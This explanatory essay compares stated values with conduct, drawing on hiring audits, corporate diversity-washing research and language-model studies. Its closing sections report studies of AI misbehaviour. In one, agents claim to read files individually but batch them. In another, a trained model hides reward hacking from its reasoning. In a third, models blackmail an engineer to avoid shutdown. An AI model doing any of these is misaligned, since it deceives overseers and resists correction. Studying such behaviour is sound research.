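Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017) combined all 28 available American field experiments on hiring, with 55,842 applications for 26,326 positions, in *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time*. They concentrated on the 24 experiments since 1989, when methods improved. White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap between white and Black applicants did not change over 25 years, and adjusting for education, occupation, research method and local labour markets made little difference. They found modest evidence that discrimination against Latinos had declined, but few experiments included Latino applicants, so that trend is less certain.

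The flat trend for Black applicants is uncertain too. The experiments covered different jobs in different cities, and with only 24 of them a slow improvement could easily go unnoticed. But a later study with more data, *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (Quillian and Lee, 2022; final version 2023), also found little change in the United States. It analysed 90 studies from six Western countries, including 30 American studies with fieldwork between 1985 and 2019. It found little change even though Quillian and Lee used a lenient test, because they thought missing a real trend would be as bad as reporting a false one.

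Researchers may be more likely to publish an experiment that finds discrimination, which would make the average ratio too high. Some of Quillian and Lee's tests suggested this kind of bias, but none suggested that it had grown or shrunk over the years. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than its persistence.

### The same employers, asked and tested

Surveys and audits usually involve different people, but *Walking the Talk?* (2005), by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, surveyed Milwaukee employers whom Pager had already tested. She had sent a white pair and a Black pair of young men to apply for a total of 350 entry-level jobs. One member of each pair said he had a criminal record for a drug offence. Months later, interviewers telephoned the employers and described a hypothetical applicant much like the tester with the record and of the same race. Of the 199 employers who took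 part, about 62% said they would be likely to hire him, whether he was white or Black.

In the audit, 17% of employers called back the white tester with a criminal record, and 5% called back the Black tester with one. Employers who told the interviewer they would probably hire such a man were no more likely to have called one back.

Part of the gap between 62% and the callback rates is unsurprising, because real applicants face competition that the survey question left out. As with LaPiere's letters, the person who answered the survey may also not have decided whom to call back. But neither point explains why employers who claimed to treat the two races alike called the white applicant back about three times as often. The study covers one city and few callbacks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

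The hotels in LaPiere's study treated Chinese guests better than their written answers suggested, while the employers in Pager's study treated Black applicants worse than their telephone answers suggested. A wish to seem respectable could explain both results. In the 1930s a hotel owner may have thought that respectable hotels turned Chinese guests away, and by 2001 an employer knew that respectable employers didn't discriminate. If each gave the conventional answer, the change in what they said mostly shows a change in convention.

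### Audits of the largest employers

Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much bigger experiment between 2019 and 2021. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a smaller proportional gap than earlier experimenters had found. In the best known of the earlier experiments, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and applications with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal (Becker Friedman Institute, *A Discrimination Report Card*, 2024). The table also includes two experiments that Kline and colleagues cite for comparison, one by John Nunley and colleagues and one by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr. The percentage-point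 difference for Bertrand and Mullainathan comes from *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019).

| Experiment | White lead in percentage points | White lead as a share of the Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) | 3.1 | 50% |
| Nunley and colleagues (2015) | 2.6 | 17% |
| Agan and Starr (2018) | 2.4 | 23% |
| Kline and colleagues (2022) | 2.1 | 9% |

The last column does not show that discrimination fell steeply. Few employers called any of Bertrand and Mullainathan's applicants, so a gap of about three points was proportionally large. The overall contact rate in the newer experiment was nearly three times as high, so the same gap would be proportionally smaller. The gap in points is also smaller, but the newer experiment tested very large companies, which may discriminate less than small ones, as a Canadian experiment found.

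Discrimination also varied widely between companies. The worst fifth accounted for 46% of the callbacks that Black applicants lost, and the best fifth for less than 5%. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than one or two of them. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), they graded 97 of the companies. In the simplest version of the grading, white applicants' average lead in callbacks was 3% at companies with the best grade and 24% at those with the worst.

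Hiring may also have changed briefly after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Kirk and Rovira (2022), in *Do black lives matter to employers?*, had already begun an audit in Boston and Philadelphia. In the first wave, 24.5% of white applicants and 17.9% of Black applicants got a positive response. In a second wave, during six weeks of protests that summer, 22.0% of white applicants and 26.6% of Black applicants did. The second wave had only 424 applications, and the reversal was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.075). Unemployment had also soared because of the pandemic.

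Kirk and Rovira couldn't tell whether the change lasted. Kline and colleagues' data suggest that it didn't, at least at large companies. They paused their experiment from March to August 2020, so they missed the weeks that Kirk and Rovira studied. But white applicants had the higher contact rate in 12 of the 13 months they covered, and the gap was not significantly different before and after the pause, even though public expressions of concern for Black Americans had reached an unusually high level in between.

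### Progress outside hiring

Hiring callbacks are only one kind of treatment, and several others improved greatly along with attitudes. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed segregation in hotels and restaurants and discrimination in employment. In Mississippi, fewer than 7% of eligible Black residents were registered to vote before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60% were two years later. Roughly one in five Black adults had finished high school in 1960, compared with nearly nine in ten by 2019. An inclusion score that rose throughout this period would have matched many real improvements in treatment.

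Hiring probably became less discriminatory at first. Quillian and Lee cite evidence that discrimination fell in the 1960s and early 1970s, after the new laws, but their American data start in 1985. By then almost every white American endorsed equal chances at work, so survey support could barely rise further. Comparing the whole rise in survey support since 1944 with callbacks since 1989 therefore exaggerates the gap between words and treatment.

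It is fairer to compare surveys and audits from the same years. The American Prospect reported that between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, fewer white Americans told pollsters that Black people were less intelligent or less hard-working than white people. The audits show no matching improvement in callbacks over that period. This discrepancy is smaller than the long survey trends suggest, but harder to dismiss.

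### Why callbacks changed so little

Social desirability, the wish to give an answer that others will approve of, fits the Milwaukee results well. If some employers stopped admitting to a preference for white workers but kept the preference, survey answers would improve without any improvement in callbacks. But many people who endorse equality probably mean it. A manager can sincerely believe in equal treatment and still feel slightly more confident about Emily than Lakisha while sorting applications. Some language models show a similar split, generating positive statements about Black people but negative responses to African American dialect.

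Differences between companies help explain how the average gap can persist despite almost universal support for equality. If a minority of employers discriminate heavily, most people can be telling the truth when they say they treat everyone alike. This explanation is limited, because Kline and colleagues couldn't rule out that all 108 companies favoured white names at least slightly. It also doesn't explain why the worst employers failed to improve.

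Weak enforcement might help explain why employers still discriminate when most people say they support racial equality. An applicant who never hears back has no way of knowing that the same résumé with another name would have got an interview, so she is unlikely to complain. In an interview for Northwestern Now's *Hiring discrimination* (2023), Quillian named enforcement and accountability as the keys to reducing discrimination. Consistent with this view, Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps in callbacks at federal contractors, which have to meet stricter standards, and much smaller gaps at companies that contacted applicants from fewer telephone numbers, a sign of centralised hiring. Central offices may apply rules where a branch manager would use his own judgment. These are correlations, and better employers may be more likely to centralise, but a company can publish a diversity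 statement without centralising its hiring or having to meet stricter standards.

Callbacks may also misstate how much harm discrimination does. They may overstate it because real job seekers, unlike fictitious ones, can sometimes learn which employers to avoid, or understate it because employers can discriminate again after the interview. Understanding Society's *Racial discrimination in employment today* (2026) describes a review of 12 experiments that followed applicants past the callback. Applicants from the racial majority got 53% more callbacks than equally qualified minority applicants, and employers discriminated substantially again when choosing among the people they had interviewed.

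## Company diversity statements: what happens when words are rewarded

American companies wrote far more about diversity in the 2010s, while audits found little change in how employers responded to Black applicants. Companies can have a financial reason to use inclusive words. Rating agencies score them on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, often using what the companies publish about themselves, and some investment funds favour companies that seem to do well on ESG.

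### Five times as many diversity words

Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Washing*, counted diversity words in about 1.4 million documents that publicly traded American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, between 2008 and 2021. These were annual reports, short reports on important events, and the statements companies send shareholders before a vote.

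The measure is a fairly careful dictionary count. Baker and colleagues took terms from two university glossaries and the UN's development goals, and research assistants read sentences containing each term. For ambiguous words such as "equity", which in a financial report often means shareholders' equity, they kept only two-word phrases that clearly concerned diversity. The final list has 989 terms.

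The data on each company's employees came from Revelio Labs, a firm that collects online profiles and estimates people's gender and race from their names and locations. Workforce diversity here means the share of American employees who are women or not white, which averaged 58%.

The average number of diversity words per company rose about fivefold over the period, while average workforce diversity rose only modestly. Companies with more diverse workforces wrote more about diversity, but workforce diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in word counts. A company whose share of women was 16 percentage points higher than another's would typically use less than 3.5% more diversity words.

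Most of the growth came from terms such as "diversity and inclusion", "racial" and "board diversity". Use of "pay equity" and "equal employment opportunity", which relate more closely to how employees are treated, stayed roughly constant. Some of the growth may reflect regulation, since in late 2020 the SEC began requiring companies to describe their "human capital".

Official data support the finding that workforces changed slowly. Large employers must report their employees' self-identified race and gender to the government each year. Bourveau, Flam and Le (2026), in *Behind the Curtain of Workforce Diversity*, found minimal increases in diversity between 2007 and 2021. Women and Hispanic people became somewhat better represented among managers, relative to their share of all employees. Black people's share of managers was about half their share of all employees in both 2007 and 2021.

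### How to identify a "diversity washer"

Baker and colleagues wanted to find companies that wrote more about diversity than their workforces seemed to justify. Each year they ranked all companies from 1 to 100 on each measure and took the difference:

diversity-washing level = percentile for diversity words − percentile for workforce diversity

They called a company a diversity washer if the result was above zero. The companies in this table are invented.

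| Company | Percentile for words | Percentile for workforce | Level | Diversity washer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | +50 | Yes |
| B | 55 | 50 | +5 | Yes |
| C | 90 | 95 | −5 | No |
| D | 20 | 70 | −50 | No |

Company C writes more about diversity than company A, but it isn't a washer because it ranks even higher for the diversity of its workforce than for how much it writes. Company B is a washer, but its rank for writing is only five places above its rank for workforce diversity.

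The label "washer" sounds more damning than it is. It depends on how companies rank against each other, so about half of all companies are washers, and about half still would be if every company became much more diverse or wrote much less about diversity. Baker and colleagues claim that washers differ from other companies on average, in ways that suggest some, though not necessarily all, are misleading people.

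### Penalties, hiring, ratings and funds

The table shows the main differences, after controls for industry, year, stock market value and several other financial characteristics.

| Outcome | Diversity washers compared with other companies | Average for all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for discrimination in a given year | Odds about 38% higher | 2.6% of companies |
| Workforce diversity one year later | 0.07 percentage points lower | 58% |
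| Diversity of junior staff three years later | 1.4 percentage points lower | 67% |
| ESG rating from Refinitiv (0 to 1) | 0.047 higher | 0.49 |
| ESG rating from Sustainalytics (0 to 100) | 1.0 higher | 54 |
| Shares held by socially responsible funds | 0.06 percentage points more | 0.26% |

Of these outcomes, the penalties come closest to measuring actual treatment. They come from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, and they cover age, religion and disability as well as race and sex. Since few companies receive one in any year, 38% higher odds amounts to a difference of less than about one percentage point. The words may also have little to do with that difference. A company can be classed as a washer because it writes a lot about diversity or because its workforce isn't diverse, and either could be associated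 with more penalties. Companies with more employees also have more people who might complain, and the analysis controls for market value but not for number of employees.

The result on later diversity is easier to interpret because Baker and colleagues controlled for each company's current diversity, in effect comparing companies with similar workforces that wrote different amounts about diversity. If the extra words described sincere plans, the companies that wrote more should have become more diverse, but they became very slightly less so. Baker and colleagues found no significant change in gender or racial diversity when they looked at each separately, so the safest conclusion is that writing more about diversity did not predict any improvement.

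The evidence that washers write more vaguely is weaker than it first appears. They used more than twice as many hedging words, such as "may", "could" and "possibly", in their sentences about diversity, but they also wrote more of these sentences. When Baker and colleagues had ChatGPT score the sentences for vagueness from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores for each company, washers scored only 0.8 points higher.

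Rating agencies gave higher scores to "diversity washers", companies that talk about diversity more than their workforces reflect it. The agencies seem to have rewarded the words themselves. When Baker and colleagues sorted companies by words and by workforce, ratings rose with the number of diversity words and had no discernible relation to actual diversity. Agencies usually can't see a company's staff records. According to its guide, Refinitiv lowers a company's score for failing to report on highly material points, so a company that treats its staff well but publishes little can lose out. Socially responsible funds also held more shares in companies that wrote more about diversity. Companies risked little by exaggerating, because courts dismissed nearly all lawsuits over unmet diversity commitments, ruling that the statements were too vague to enforce.

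### Limits of the evidence

Many of these results become statistically insignificant when Baker and colleagues use firm fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time instead of with other companies. So the results show that companies that write a lot about diversity tend to have better ratings, but not that a company could improve its rating by writing more. Companies that write a lot may also have larger public relations departments that do other things raters like. However, most companies' washing levels changed little from year to year, which makes any effect within a company hard to detect. The decline in later diversity remains statistically significant in a version of the within-company comparison.

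The workforce data have problems too. Guessing race and gender from names produces errors, and online profiles over-represent office workers, although Revelio Labs tries to correct for this. The definition of diversity is also crude, since a company that employed only white women would score 100%.

The make-up of a workforce is only a rough proxy for how an employer treats people. It depends on who lives nearby and who applies, and it doesn't show who gets promoted or paid fairly. A workforce can also become more diverse without any effort by the employer. The white share of the American working-age population fell from 76.9% in 1989 to 55.4% in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A more diverse workforce isn't 'DEI-motivated discrimination'*. The modest rise in workforce diversity may therefore owe little to company policy. Audit studies measure treatment more directly, because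 they compare how employers respond to fictitious applicants who differ only in their names.

### What companies do after a scandal

*The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* (Larcker, McClure and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *Diversity Washing*, studied how listed American companies responded to news about discrimination or inequality at work between 2008 and 2022. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) Afterwards, the companies discussed diversity 17.6% more in their statements to shareholders, 16.1% more in their social responsibility reports and 11.5% more on Twitter.

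Their hiring changed much less. The share of new employees who were women or not white rose by about half a percentage point, almost entirely in junior jobs and in departments such as administration. The same groups' share of departing employees rose by nearly as much. Overall diversity increased by 0.37 percentage points. Companies that increased their diversity language more did not change their hiring more.

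Investors may be harder to impress than rating agencies. After a controversy, the companies' shares underperformed similar shares by about 3% a year, but Larcker and colleagues found no such underperformance at companies that increased their diverse hiring. This is some evidence that investors don't reward words alone, but it doesn't prove that the hiring protected the share price, since better-run companies may both hire differently and perform better.

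### Avoiding the words that software counts

These studies don't clearly show whether companies choose words with a particular measure in mind. Research on a different score, which measures how negative a financial report sounds, provides clearer evidence.

*When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) introduced a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Many researchers had been using a general-purpose Harvard dictionary, but almost three-quarters of the words it marked as negative, such as the ordinary accounting term "liability", are not usually negative in a company report. The new list made it easier for investors to use software to judge the tone of thousands of reports.

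Companies then began to avoid the words on the list. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, estimated how much of each company's readership was software, based on automated downloads of its filings and whether its shareholders had the technology to analyse them. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut their use of the newly listed words relative to companies with few.

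The timing matters because companies could not deliberately avoid the words on the new list before two academics published it. If these companies had simply had less bad news to report, the change would have had no particular reason to begin at that point. It would also have been unlikely to show up more in the words on the new list than in those on the old Harvard one. Something else could have happened to the same companies at the same time, but it would have to explain both the timing and the difference between the lists.

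Cao and colleagues found further evidence of adaptation after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that represents words in context. A more sophisticated measure may therefore not solve the problem for long. The effect was stronger at companies with more to gain from a positive tone, such as those that needed outside funding, and at companies less likely to be sued over it.

Baker and colleagues counted diversity words in annual reports, among other documents. If companies will edit annual reports to suit software that looks for negative words, they could probably also edit them to suit software that looks for inclusive ones. This might even be easier, because a company has to disclose bad results somehow but can add a paragraph about belonging whatever its record.

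### The retreat from diversity language

In 2025 diversity language became a legal risk in the United States. That January, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal contractors to certify that they had no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law, and his administration later investigated large companies over their programmes. In April 2026 IBM agreed, without admitting liability, to pay more than $17 million to settle claims that its diversity practices broke its obligations as a federal contractor. Those practices allegedly included linking executives' bonuses to demographic targets.

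Companies changed their words quickly. In 2024, 97% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, included some diversity-related disclosure in their annual reports, and 90% used "DEI" or a similar term. Among those that had filed by early 2026, 55% included such a disclosure and 8% used such a term, according to Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy, in *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*. Governance Intelligence reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA deleted its diversity section.

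Some of this was relabelling. Even before the election, between 2023 and 2024, the 100 largest companies used terms such as "DEI" and "diversity" 22% less in one type of report and milder ones such as "belonging" 59% more, according to an analysis in Fortune (2024). A dictionary count limited to the older terms would overstate the retreat. But relabelling offers limited legal protection. In February 2026 the head of the EEOC wrote to the 500 largest American companies, warning that programmes with names like "Belonging" could also be unlawful.

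A company's workforce can't change nearly as fast as the wording of its annual reports. Suppose a company replaces 15% of its staff each year, and the share of women and people of colour among new hires drops from 59% to 55%. If the mix of people leaving stays the same, their share of the whole workforce falls by only 0.6 percentage points in the first year. An inclusion score based on the term "DEI" would meanwhile have fallen by about 90%.

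There is little direct evidence on how workforces have changed. Washington Technology's *Nearly 7 out of 10 Top 100 firms have no Black execs* (2026) covers senior executives at 100 large technology contractors to the federal government. The share who were not white fell from 13.1% to 11.8% in a year, and the number of companies with no Black executives rose from 59 to 68, although the number of Black women executives rose from 19 to 24. These figures cover few people, in unusually exposed companies, and are weak evidence about ordinary employees. Economy-wide, Black women's employment fell by 319,000 between February and July 2025, but S&P Global attributed part of that to cuts in the federal workforce.

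Some practices did change. American employers eliminated more than 2,600 diversity jobs between early 2023 and May 2025, about 13% of the total, according to an analysis published by OPB (2025). But this figure also depends on wording, because the analysts searched for terms like "diversity" in job titles and descriptions. A company that only renamed a diversity job could have appeared to eliminate it.

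Company diversity statements have also become harder to check. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose how many women sit on their boards fell from 91% to 60% in a year, according to Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025). Most large companies still publish something about their workforces, but those that stop may not be typical. When a court case led to the release of confidential staff data from federal contractors in 2023, Bourveau and colleagues found that companies with fewer managers from racial minorities had been less likely to publish their figures voluntarily. If the same is true now, published figures will overstate the share of managers from racial minorities at the average company.

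### Numerical targets

Some diversity statements are more informative than others. In *Diversity targets*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that 180 companies in the S&P 1500 disclosed a target for employee diversity between 2008 and 2020. Diversity increased at companies with targets. Companies were more likely to meet a target if it was a specific number, applied to the whole workforce and referred to a future date.

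However, the increase began before the companies announced their targets, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. Wei Cai, one of the researchers, suggests that a company may work on diversity for a while and then decide to publish a target. In that case, the target is good evidence of what the company is doing, even if publishing it changes nothing. The researchers also found that ESG ratings did not change when companies disclosed targets. Raters may therefore favour companies that talk a lot about diversity while giving little extra credit for publishing a target that outsiders can check.

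Specific wording can still have some effect. Chicago Booth's *Advertising Measurable Hiring Goals Attracts a More Diverse Pipeline* describes experiments which found that employers attract more diverse applicants when they advertise measurable goals. A more diverse applicant pool won't necessarily lead to more diverse hiring, because the same employers still decide whom to call back.

Delikat and colleagues found that hiring goals are also among the statements companies have cut most since 2024. Of the S&P 500 companies that still wrote about diversity in early 2026, 75% used the word "inclusion" and 53% used "culture", neither of which commits a company to hiring anyone.

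## Language models: what they say about values and what they do

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers can ask a model about a group and then test what it decides about members of that group, much as Pager and Quillian did with employers in Milwaukee. They often find a value–action gap, a difference between stated values and actual choices. With a model, they can also repeat the same case thousands of times, changing a single detail.

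### Prejudice that direct questions miss

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) ran something close to an audit study on five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but varied the dialect of a text rather than the name on a résumé. They showed the models short texts in African American English, which many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. In the best-controlled version, each text had a counterpart with the same meaning in the other dialect. The prompts never mentioned race.

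The newer models gave mostly positive descriptions when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, but when shown the dialect instead, they associated its speakers with words like "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any psychologists had recorded among Americans since such surveys began in 1933.

The models' decisions also varied with dialect. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

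No court would convict someone on the basis of a short social media post, so we can learn little about real trials from these percentages. The difference between the dialects is more informative. Hofmann and colleagues also found that training models on people's ratings of their answers, a standard way to make chatbots more agreeable, improved the models' statements about Black people but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect. Raters who see one answer at a time can easily spot an insult about Black people and mark it down, but they can't tell that the model would have treated another dialect better.

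Bai and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in eight models trained to avoid bias. Their paper, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, covers 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models did well when asked outright whether they agreed with a stereotype. But when asked to pair words with names or groups, they tended to follow the stereotypes. They also tended to recommend people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical ones.

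The bias showed up most clearly when a model had to choose between two people, and much less when it judged one person at a time. This makes the test somewhat artificial, because a model that has to give two jobs to two people knows little about them except their names, while an employer's system would normally have their résumés as well. But employers do want such systems to rank applicants against one another. The models in both studies are now old, so these gaps may be much larger or smaller in the models people use at the end of 2026.

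### Stated values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested a much wider range of values. They used 56 from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including equality, loyalty and social power. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. For every value in every scenario, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

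The researchers asked seven models to rate how far they agreed with a value in a given scenario and, in a separate task, to choose between two actions. To reduce the effect of phrasing, they averaged the answers over eight versions of each prompt. The table shows how often the two answers conflicted, out of 7,392 pairs for each model.

| Model | Agreed with the value but chose against it | Disagreed with the value but chose in line with it | Share of pairs in conflict |
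|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

In most of Claude Sonnet 4's conflicts, the model agreed with a value in words but chose against it, as the food companies did. In nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, it disagreed with the value in words but chose in line with it. Someone who judged both models by their stated values would therefore expect too much of Claude Sonnet 4 and too little of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

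Shen and colleagues describe the models' consistency as alarmingly low, but this partly reflects how they scored it. Their main measure, the F1 score, leaves out every pair in which a model both agreed with a value and chose accordingly:

F1 = 2 × (pairs with two disagreements) / (2 × (pairs with two disagreements) + pairs in conflict)

Suppose a model agrees both times in 75 pairs out of 100, disagrees both times in 10 and gives conflicting answers in 15. Its answers match in 85% of pairs, but its F1 score is only 20 / 35 = 0.57, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's. The 85% is also weak evidence that the model weighs anything, because a model that agreed with every value and always picked the action that expressed it would match in every pair.

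Some of the conflicts may not be real. Human annotators judged about 88% of a sample of the actions to be correct, so mislabelled actions could account for some of the 14% to 19%. Others depend on how you interpret an action. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as an endorsement of social power, but many managers do the same things without wanting to dominate anyone.

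### When written reasoning doesn't help

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers hope this will keep models from acting against their values, as stopping to think might for a person. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, using 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice on a dilemma.

For each scenario, a model first rated whether good advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then gave the advice twice, once straight away and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. A second AI system labelled the values that the advice promoted. Rakshit and colleagues scored how closely those labels matched the model's ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would score about 0.3.

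Rakshit and colleagues tested four models on a sample of 500 scenarios. Without reasoning, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48. With reasoning, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored about 0.04 lower, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.02 higher. The researchers call the failure pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the answer into line with the model's stated values.

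The name may be too harsh, because considering a value and deciding that it doesn't matter is a normal part of deliberation. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice, which lowered its score if it had earlier rated the value as one to encourage. The four steps of reasoning also came from the researchers' prompt, so the result may not apply to models that developers have trained extensively to reason.

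Rakshit and colleagues then tried to close the gap with a system that compared a model's output with its stated values and rewrote the output. Rewriting GPT-4o's reasoning raised the score only from 0.43 to 0.44, while rewriting its final answer raised it from 0.45 to 0.58. Some of this gain may reflect Goodhart's law, because the rewriting system detected values with the same method as the final test. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred the rewritten answers about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties.

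All of these studies compare one piece of text with another. Choosing a described action or giving advice is closer to conduct than endorsing a value is, but the model still only produces an answer.

### Why reading the text is not enough

AI agents, which are models that can open files, run programs and use other tools, leave a record of what they do. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares that record with what the agents wrote. In its main example, an auditor tells an assistant to open 50 files one at a time. The assistant replies that it will read each file individually, then summarises all 50 with a single command.

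Shin argues that nobody can reliably detect this from the assistant's text, however carefully they read it. The reason is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text if it opened every file) / P(text if it used one command)

Suppose you initially think the assistant is equally likely to have done either, so the odds are 1 to 1. If it would write "I have read each file individually" in both cases, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the odds are still 1 to 1 after you read the sentence. A more intelligent reader would do no better, because the text doesn't contain the information she needs. Shin bases his version of the argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that analysing a message can't add information about its source.

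The same argument applies to inclusion scores. If two pork producers publish the same paragraph about animal care but only one looks after its pigs, a dictionary count, a word embedding and the best language model of 2026 will all give them the same score. Better methods can extract more of what a text contains, but someone still has to check how the pigs are treated.

The argument holds only to the extent that the texts are the same, and in practice they often differ a little. Shin asked six AI systems to classify 29 pairs of sessions from the text alone. They were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. An automatic check of the agents' records was right at least 95% of the time. An auditor could also make the texts differ, for example by hiding an error in one file and seeing whether the assistant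 reports it.

Nine people who read the same texts did worse. The agent had followed the instructions in 15 of the sessions, and the majority of the readers recognised none of these. Random guessing would have got about five right, so the readers seem to have favoured the wrong answers. The readers weren't experts and there were few sessions, so this result doesn't show how well professional auditors would do.

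In Shin's most striking result, six models followed the instructed procedure in none of 60 sessions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Small 24B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All six date from 2024 or 2025, and the result applies only to a default wording of the request ("check these files"). When the user explicitly told the models not to read the files in a batch, four of the six complied in at least 90% of sessions, though GPT-4o still never did. In another experiment, a single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions.

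Compliance also depended heavily on the task. The models almost always obeyed when Shin told them to record a reason for each decision (97%), but rarely when he told them to find and mask personal information before analysing a document (4%). Recording a reason means writing text, so a reader would notice if a model falsely claimed to have done it. Masking information is a separate step that a model can skip.

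Shin argues that what models say differs from what they do because developers reward them for text that people like. If the reward depends only on the text, honest work and a false claim of honest work receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the honest work. Shin goes too far in concluding that this gap is inevitable, because a reward that ignores conduct doesn't rule out good conduct, and developers can also reward what an agent does. But the argument explains why rewarding good answers can't be relied on to produce good behaviour.

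### A penalty that hid bad behaviour

Training with rewards and penalties can also make a model's words less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally did this to one of its own models. During training, Google penalized the model for reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to earn the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model might alter a test so that faulty code passes. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, where the model often mentioned that it was taking a shortcut.

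The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while the features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

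For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 were silent. If the 26% increase applies to shortcuts as a whole, there would have been 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent, which is roughly four times as many silent shortcuts as before. Anyone who judged the model by counting words about hacking would have thought its behaviour was improving quickly while it was getting worse.

This was one small training run, and Google did not use the resulting model in any product. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the first model stopped mentioning it. The companies that cut negative words from their annual reports after 2011 did something similar, though presumably on purpose. A model can do this without any plan to deceive. If training penalizes a sentence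 that admits to a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the sentence out, which is often easier than solving the problem without the shortcut.

Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. This reasoning is useful evidence partly because nobody rewards or punishes the model for it. Similarly, Kant trusted the onlookers of the French Revolution because they had nothing to gain.

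### Training in values that changed behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that some training in how to talk about values carried over to what Anthropic's Claude models did. They tested the models as agents in dilemmas where a model can pursue its goal by unethical means. For example, a model that learns it will be shut down may have the chance to blackmail an engineer. The tests record which tools the model uses, so they measure conduct more directly than a choice between two descriptions does, although the situations are fictional.

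The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons to the user, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples, so the explanations probably caused most of the further drop.

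Training on advice brought the rate as low as training on the largest set of dilemmas did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In the advice examples, a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave. The AI never uses a tool or faces a dilemma of its own in these examples, but the trained model still behaved better when it acted as an agent.

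The quality of the advice in the training examples mattered a great deal. For each example, Claude wrote a first answer and then revised it using the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the revision, the answers were ordinary, sensible-sounding advice, and the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than the original 22%. With the revision, the rate was about 1%.

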